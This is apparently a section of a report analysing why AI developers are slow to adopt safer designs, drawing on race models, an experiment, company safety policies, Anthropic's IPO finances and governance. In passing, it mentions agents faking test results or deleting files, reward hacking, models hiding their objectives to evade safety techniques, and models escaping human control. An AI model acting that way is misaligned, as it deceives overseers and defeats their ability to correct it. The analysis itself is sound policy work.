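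A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The capability spread μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks, so when μ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, and the model looks for a level of safety from which none of them would gain by moving alone, known as a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

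- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The winning AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and a team values its own success more than a rival's by e, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams choose the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne), and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

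| Number of teams | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A team has more incentive to cut corners when it has more rivals. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning by ε/μ however many rivals it has, but a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from the flaws in its own AI.

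Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers' situation resembles the last case, because public benchmarks show them roughly how close their competitors are.

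The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure e or μ for real companies. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to a rival slowing down.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

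They also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

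In this model, extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they can reduce the danger when the number of firms is below the critical number and increase it when the number is above. When there are few firms, richer ones may spend more on safety as well as on speed. If alternative designs are too expensive, cheaper computing power would make them more affordable, but companies in a crowded market might spend the savings on going faster.

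Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players, which could be countries or companies, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. V is its economic value, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

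Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only when the leader's payoff is positive, which requires:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, a player will deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is profitable only above 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20, so both would rather lead. Raising D to 1,000 raises the threshold for profitability to 262.5, but the players still deploy above 12.5.

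Tan concludes from this that "warning shots" (disasters that fall short of ending civilisation) would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This is too strong even for his own model, because a disaster that convinced both players that AGI was less safe would lower π, and the first threshold depends on π. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example above, the players would wait until AGI was worth 20 instead of 12.5. A disaster could also lead governments to change the payoffs. The argument works better against the narrower hope that fear of a larger catastrophe will be enough on its own to slow the race.

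A worrying result of the model is that developers have an extra incentive to deploy first if they consider themselves more careful than their rivals. If a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6, it sees a greater risk of catastrophe in following than in leading. With the same numbers as before, that player would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier follows the same reasoning, which gives the company a stronger reason to hurry the more dangerous it believes AI to be.

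The model's result depends on excluding the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example where AGI is worth 20, both players would get zero by waiting, which is better than losing 14 or 20. Tan justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way, so rivals will accelerate by default. His result describes how companies would behave if they could not stop together, but it does not establish whether they could.

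### When a shared danger restrains competitors

One objection to the race explanation is that a catastrophe would ruin the winner too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this risk would restrain two profit-seeking firms. In the paper's model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

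The outcome depends on how high the danger is:

| Risk of disaster once AI outruns safety research | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Low | Racing only |
| Intermediate | Racing or pacing |
| High | Pacing only |

Pacing means that firms which are level keep in step with safety research. In the simplest version, the yearly rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Let G be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Starting level with safety research, the firms are better off pacing together than racing together if:

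λ ≥ (1 − g)G

If racing would make profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the speed of racing, pacing development to match it lowers the firms' profit growth by 10 percentage points. Pacing is still worthwhile if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 10% a year. Whether either firm would break away also depends on how much profit it could take from the other by getting ahead.

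A greater danger can therefore restrain these firms, whereas it does not change what Tan's players do. The main reason is that the firms can watch each other and respond. A firm that speeds up cannot end the game at once, and a joint pause removes the danger once safety research catches up. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their most capable systems until release, because one firm could build a large lead before its competitor noticed. AI developers do use unreleased models internally, sometimes for months.

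In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how firms' knowledge of each other affects whether they stop racing, assuming that stopping is permanent. When firms can see at once that a rival has stopped, they stop at or before the point where the danger outweighs the profit from advancing further. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, both race until disaster, even when both would have been willing to stop.

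These results are compatible with the earlier finding that information increases risk, because they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues considered information about how capable each team is, which lets a leader see when a rival is close. Fudenberg and Koh consider information about whether a rival has slowed down, which gives a firm a reason to slow down too.

A company can be too willing to risk a catastrophe that would harm it too, because most of the harm would fall on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this externality from the contest to be first. In his main scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held every lab to the single pace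 that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

Gan attributes the gap in risk to both the contest to be first and indifference to other people's losses. In the main scenario, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, but the contest's share depends on the order of removal and averages 65% over both orders. In a scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%. Both causes therefore matter, but the contest matters more in the main scenario.

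The scenario's length and risk are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan also assumes how fast the labs race, then works out how strong competition must be to explain that speed. His results show what would follow if companies behaved this way, so they are not evidence that companies do.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to moving more carefully can lead its competitors to slow down. Gan finds that competitors slow down only partway, so restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. The two results are compatible, but a company that adopted a slower, safer design alone would bear the whole burden and get only a small part of the safety that an industry-wide change could bring.

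### An experiment with human players

Most of the evidence for race models is theoretical. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paid people to play a race game. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each acting as a company developing a technology. Their main statistical analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

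In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more per round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback that would cost the winner everything earned in the game. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would have 68 each before any setback, but with a maximum risk of 60% they could expect to keep only about 27. If both played safe,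 however, either could break a tie by choosing Unsafe once.

Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. When a participant was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

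The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the first-round choice. It also did not hold for participants who had just chosen Unsafe.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people would have played more safely without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the economic models centre on a shared catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han list both limitations. Their most useful result for AI companies is that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe move, but it came from an exploratory analysis of a short game among strangers and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

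### Competitors in company safety policies

Company policies provide more direct evidence, because developers have stated in them how a rival's behaviour could change their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version added a clause allowing OpenAI to lower these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI explained that such a release would make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger.

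Before making a change under the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the other release had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If every company followed the same rule, standards could fall towards, but not below, those of the least careful developer. That is less severe than the race to the bottom in the simplest models of competition, though one careless company could still weaken safeguards across the industry.

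OpenAI added stricter requirements in 2026, which shows that a company can also tighten its rules while competing with other developers, at least after its own models have caused problems.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause training if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this unconditional pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

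Fudenberg and Koh describe this reasoning, in which a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. It also agrees with Gan's finding that restraint by one lab achieves relatively little. The history of the pledge gives less support to the idea that one company's commitment will slow the others. The pledge lasted about two and a half years, and no competitor is known to have slowed its development because of it. But it may never have been credible enough to test that idea fairly, since Anthropic could revise it at any time.

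In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down in developing AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. A company that had dropped its own pledge because of competitors would have good reason to want a rule that bound those competitors too. According to UChicago Harris, the race model also predicts that companies may ask for common rules, because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

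The policies support the claim that competition affects developers' decisions about safeguards and pauses. They are weaker evidence about alternative designs, which neither clause mentions. A company can also blame rivals for a decision it wanted to make for other reasons. A stricter test would be whether a developer accepts a binding rule once its competitors accept it too.

### Reliability as a selling point

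Customers pay for reliability. A business that uses AI to write software does not want an agent that fakes test results or deletes files. If a safer design produced fewer of these faults, it could attract customers and help its developer compete. In race models, safety usually only slows a company down. Gan's model cannot show this benefit to developers because it leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs.

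The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose that customers value reliability enough to cancel half of the competitive disadvantage of safety, so that the team with the highest c − s/2 wins. Cutting corners then gives a team half as much advantage, and the equilibrium level of safety doubles to 2μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. For five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If customers cancelled the whole disadvantage, every team would choose complete safety.

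Training on human feedback made OpenAI's models both better behaved and more popular. But customers reward a developer only for fixing faults they notice and care about. Reward hacking in coding tasks is one such fault, so it is a promising target for LawZero's first demonstrations. Customers would not notice a small chance that a model escapes human control in their daily use of it.

### Talk of a race

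Another objection is that developers help create the race by describing it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the view that a country should race whatever its opponent does. They argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country deciding whether to race cannot treat its opponent's speed as fixed.

Developers often give competition with China as a reason for moving quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The paper argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American company that gave up safety to stay ahead of China could help start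 such a race.

Fudenberg and Koh's work on trust suggests how talk could have this effect. In their model, firms race until disaster when each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Repeated claims that a rival is unstoppable could create that belief even if the claims were false. The LessWrong post similarly objects to calling the race a prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who accepts that description will think an agreement is hopeless without enforcement.

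This objection is stronger against the claim that rivalry with China slows adoption than against the race explanation as a whole. American developers also compete with one another, and they would know their competitors are advancing quickly even without rhetoric about a race. A company that talked less about racing could still lose customers to a better model released the following month.

### Choosing a design instead of a level of safety

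Race models also represent safety as a quantity that developers can reduce gradually. A developer can shorten testing or loosen a filter by small amounts, but it either trains its main model in a new way or does not. A large improvement in safety might be worth a large delay, even when each small precaution is not worth the delay it causes.

A change to the model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose that n teams all use the conventional method, which is safe with probability s₀. One team considers an alternative that is safe with probability s₁ but puts it at a disadvantage of k, measured as a fraction of the capability spread. Switching multiplies its chance of winning by (1 − k)ⁿ. If the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, it should switch when:

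(1 − k)ⁿ × s₁ > s₀

The largest disadvantage worth accepting depends on how safe the team thinks its present method is:

| Team's estimate of safety | Largest acceptable disadvantage with 2 teams | Largest acceptable disadvantage with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional 50%, alternative 90% | 25% | 11% |
| Conventional 95%, alternative 99% | 2% | 0.8% |

A developer that considered the current method very dangerous could rationally switch to a much safer design on its own, even if it had four competitors and cared only about itself. If it considered the current method fairly safe, it would accept almost no competitive disadvantage to switch. Competition and confidence in the current method are therefore hard to separate as explanations for slow adoption, because competition deters a company from switching far more when it already believes the alternative would add little safety.

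The calculation also depends heavily on how much safer an alternative design would make a developer's flagship model, and on how far behind its competitors the change would leave the developer. No developer has published an estimate of either.

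## Investors, revenue and company structure

Frontier developers spend so much on computing power that whoever pays for it could influence how they build AI. Investors might refuse to fund a company that fell behind while changing its design, and managers might avoid the change for fear of losing funding. Anthropic published its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026, so outsiders can now check parts of this explanation. Delay would be expensive for Anthropic, but its ordinary shareholders have almost no power over its decisions.

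### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. It published the prospectus on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff.

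OpenAI is not as far along in going public. It filed its own confidential papers in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* describes a listing planned for 2027 and quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the company would go public "when we feel is the right time for us". Until then, most figures for OpenAI come from its executives or from leaks.

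Even Anthropic's figures vary in reliability. US rules require a prospectus to contain audited annual accounts but let a company include unaudited figures for the months since. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Anthropic lost more than $50 billion in 2024 and 2025 together, a total that should rest on audited accounts. The 2026 figures are the company's own, and most come from an amended prospectus of 2 November, summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In September, Axios cited unnamed sources for OpenAI's figures.

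| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's net loss, 2024 and 2025 | More than $50 billion | Annual accounts, which must be audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic's operating loss, January to September 2026 | About $1.3 billion | Sum of company statements |
| Anthropic's net loss, January to September 2026 | About $104 billion | Company statement |
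| Anthropic's committed purchases and leases | About $895 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI's recurring revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion a year | Unnamed sources |

The $104 billion loss is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares became more valuable, the company had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss, although it paid out no money. In the first half of the year, this charge made up $72.4 billion of a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The ordinary business lost $693 million in those six months, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss again in the third, so it is close to breaking even.

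Neither company has published a forecast of its losses. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029, but the business has since grown so much that the projection is unreliable.

Anthropic's largest obligation is for computing power. Press estimates of its commitments range from $475 billion to $895 billion, partly because they count different contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that two of these contracts require Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by some time in 2029. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, which also develops the competing Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

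### How money could discourage a change of design

Under these contracts, Anthropic could use the same chips to train a model with a different objective instead of using the conventional method, but it has to keep earning. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk that it defaults on its financing.

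Anthropic is not close to default, however. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing brought in about $79 billion more, and chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together, these sums would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over. Anthropic could easily afford to test an alternative on small models, and it could probably survive a delay of several months to its main product.

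The delay would still cost it a great deal, because the company is growing so fast. If revenue grows by a fraction g each quarter and a change of design holds that growth back by d quarters, the company earns this share of what it would otherwise have earned:

1 / (1 + g)^d

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, an eight-month delay, an illustrative figure for a design that needs three times the compute, would leave revenue at about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. If growth slowed to 10% a quarter, revenue would be at 78%. Payments for compute would be the same in both cases. This calculation overstates the loss if customers keep increasing their use of the old model during the delay, and understates it if they leave.

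The delay would also cost shareholders money. A share's value depends on future profits, which investors discount because they have to wait for them. If investors expect a return of 12% a year, pushing every future profit back by eight months reduces the company's value by about 7%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of roughly $109 billion, even if it loses no customers.

But a catastrophe would wipe out those profits as well, so a purely selfish shareholder might accept a delay that made one less likely. Let q be the probability of such a catastrophe with the current design and q′ the probability with the new one. The delay, t years at a required return r, pays for itself when:

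(1 − q′) / (1 + r)^t > 1 − q

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Someone who believed the higher figure should accept the eight-month delay if the new design cut the risk to below about 19%. For someone who believed the lower figure, the risk would have to fall below 3%. The desire for profit does not by itself explain why some investors would reject such a trade. They might think the danger is much smaller, doubt that the design would work, or reason that a change by one company would not reduce the danger from its competitors.

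Revenue from agents gives developers a more specific reason to avoid some designs. Business customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30%. Brockman said the first half of 2026 was hard because the company struggled to win customers for AI that writes software on its own, a market where Anthropic's Claude Code was prominent. A developer that replaced its agent with a system that only answers questions would leave that market to its competitors.

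Customers can also leave quickly. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and its five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer that made its model less capable for the sake of safety could lose sales within weeks.

Amodei disputes that safety and sales conflict. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that year that businesses want models they can understand and easily control. This is plausible for faults that customers see, such as deleted files. If he is right, a design that clearly reduced reward hacking should attract money. LawZero's planned demonstration would test both his claim and LawZero's own.

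AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which is another way for growth to influence technical decisions. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year. During that time, a researcher who argued for a slow and uncertain design change would put their colleagues' savings at risk as well as their own.

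Financial stakes could plausibly influence decisions at AI companies, but the effect is hard to measure. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal financial motive but not their wish for the company to succeed. OpenAI used shares more directly to influence its staff. Until May 2024, employees who left had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported it.

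### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Many are routine, but several concern how it builds its models:

- AI may advance faster than Anthropic can evaluate new models and put safeguards in place.
- Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors.
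- Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- Dangerous abilities may appear only after release. Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", in words quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.
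- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.
- A serious incident at another company could bring a public backlash and strict regulation for everyone.

The possibility of retraining matters most for the choice of design, because a company that uses the conventional method may also have to pay to switch, at a time it cannot predict. An alternative would be relatively cheaper for a company that expected to retrain its models anyway. Anthropic gave no probability or price for retraining, so investors cannot compare the costs of the two approaches.

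In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of the business plan, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. That plan would favour designs that existing models can already improve.

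Anthropic told buyers not to expect dividends in the foreseeable future and said it could not assure them that it would achieve its public purpose.

Anthropic's risk disclosures are weak evidence of how likely it thinks each danger is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the disclosures do weaken the excuse that shareholders would object if safety slowed the company's growth, since anyone who bought shares after reading them would find it hard to complain about that later. Buyers had read them and still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's initial range of $70 to $78.

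Investors' tolerance for warnings does not show that they will tolerate costs. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, though this promise will be more credible once the company has lost money by keeping it. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

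### OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety

Safety researchers and product teams within a company compete for the same chips. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

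This was a smaller commitment than a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have. If its computing power grew fourfold a year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be just over 1% of the total two years later.

OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never received the share of computing power it was promised. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never provided the promised share. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

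OpenAI's Superalignment team researched conventional models rather than an alternative design. A team working on an alternative would need the same scarce chips and take years to produce anything to sell. OpenAI's later spending on internal monitoring suggests it could find plenty of computing power for safety when the safeguard protected systems it was already using.

No public evidence shows that investors asked OpenAI to withhold the chips. Managers could have made that choice themselves, since they also wanted better products. A rejected request for compute leaves little evidence outside the company.

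### What the company structures can require

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore accept lower profits for safety without breaking their duty to shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports Gadinis's view that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

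Delaware law lets directors of a public benefit corporation sacrifice some profit for safety, but does little to require it. Directors meet their duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model can't sue under this law. A court would be very unlikely to order a company to adopt a particular training method.

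Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company's performance through their share. That single special share lets them choose directors. News reports often describe this as the power to elect a majority of the board, but Ortutay shows that the arrangement is more complicated:

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
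| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent |

The trustees can replace three directors if they think the company is neglecting safety. They can't install a majority against the founders' wishes or make everyday decisions for management. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has helped choose directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it is not publicly known to have removed one over safety. It could appoint directors who favour testing alternative designs, but it could not order a test.

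The founders hold their 50.1% of the vote through another special share. They keep it until about three years after fewer than three of them remain. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, refuse to buy more or complain, but they cannot outvote the founders. This protects the company from investors who want faster growth, but it would equally allow the founders to resist investors who wanted more safety.

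At OpenAI, the nonprofit has stronger formal powers. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation also promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, and it could in principle fund a trial of an alternative safety design itself.

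The nonprofit's earlier board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

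The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company's value depended on employees who could quit. A board that tried to impose an expensive design change on unwilling staff would face the same problem. It would be more likely to succeed if the researchers supported the change, so persuading them with evidence may matter more than giving the board more legal powers.

### The money available to alternatives

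LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Some reports gave $40 million, which may be the same amount in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was then worth about C$41 million. By April 2026 the total had reached about US$35 million. Reports in September put support from Canada and Germany at up to C$300 million. That is about US$215 million at an exchange rate of 1.4, which fits Bengio's later figure of more than $200 million. The C$300 million is a maximum, and LawZero may receive the money in stages.

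Funding from the Canadian and German governments has transformed LawZero's prospects, but it equals little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. LawZero could use the money to train and test models of modest size, but it could not compete for long with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power.

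The funding of Safe Superintelligence suggests that investors will sometimes back an AI company that does not promise fast commercial growth. Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They said it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had provided about $3 billion and valued the company at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell.

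Some investors will wait years for a return if they trust the founder and expect the return to be enormous. This undermines the strongest version of the investor explanation, that no private investor will fund a developer that refuses to release products early. LawZero is a nonprofit and cannot offer investors such a return, but a company working on a similar design could.

The case is limited evidence because Safe Superintelligence has not disclosed its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is an alternative safety design or how safe it is. Its investors may have been betting on Sutskever's record of finding more capable methods. Its $3 billion is only about 4% of what Anthropic must pay out over the next year. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that this comparison is misleading, because large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers.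 He also said the company might release something before superintelligence after all, partly because people benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. He did not attribute this to his investors.

### Investors' influence on particular decisions

The best evidence that investors caused a decision would be a condition attached to their money, or a choice that managers reversed when investors objected. Showing that investors profited from the decision is not enough.

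Investors tied some of OpenAI's funding to a change in its legal form, but they did not dictate the result. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, and announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit still appoints the board.

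Altman's return is weaker evidence because investors, staff and Microsoft all pushed for it, and nobody can separate their effects. The superalignment team's lost compute is weaker still, since the known accounts describe decisions by managers. None of these cases concerned a different way of training OpenAI's main models.

Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. They profit when Anthropic uses more chips, so they would have no obvious reason to oppose a safer design just because it needed more compute, though they would have a reason if Anthropic could not sell it.

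Anthropic's conduct suggests that its managers can refuse money when they care enough. The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court rather than give way, and warned investors that it could lose customers over the dispute. This was a decision about how people may use the models, which is much easier to make than a change in how the company trains them. But the founders accepted that loss of business, hold a majority of the votes and have more than $200 billion available, so it is difficult to argue that investors' objections would prevent them from paying for a small trial of another design.

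## Showing a safety benefit before a failure

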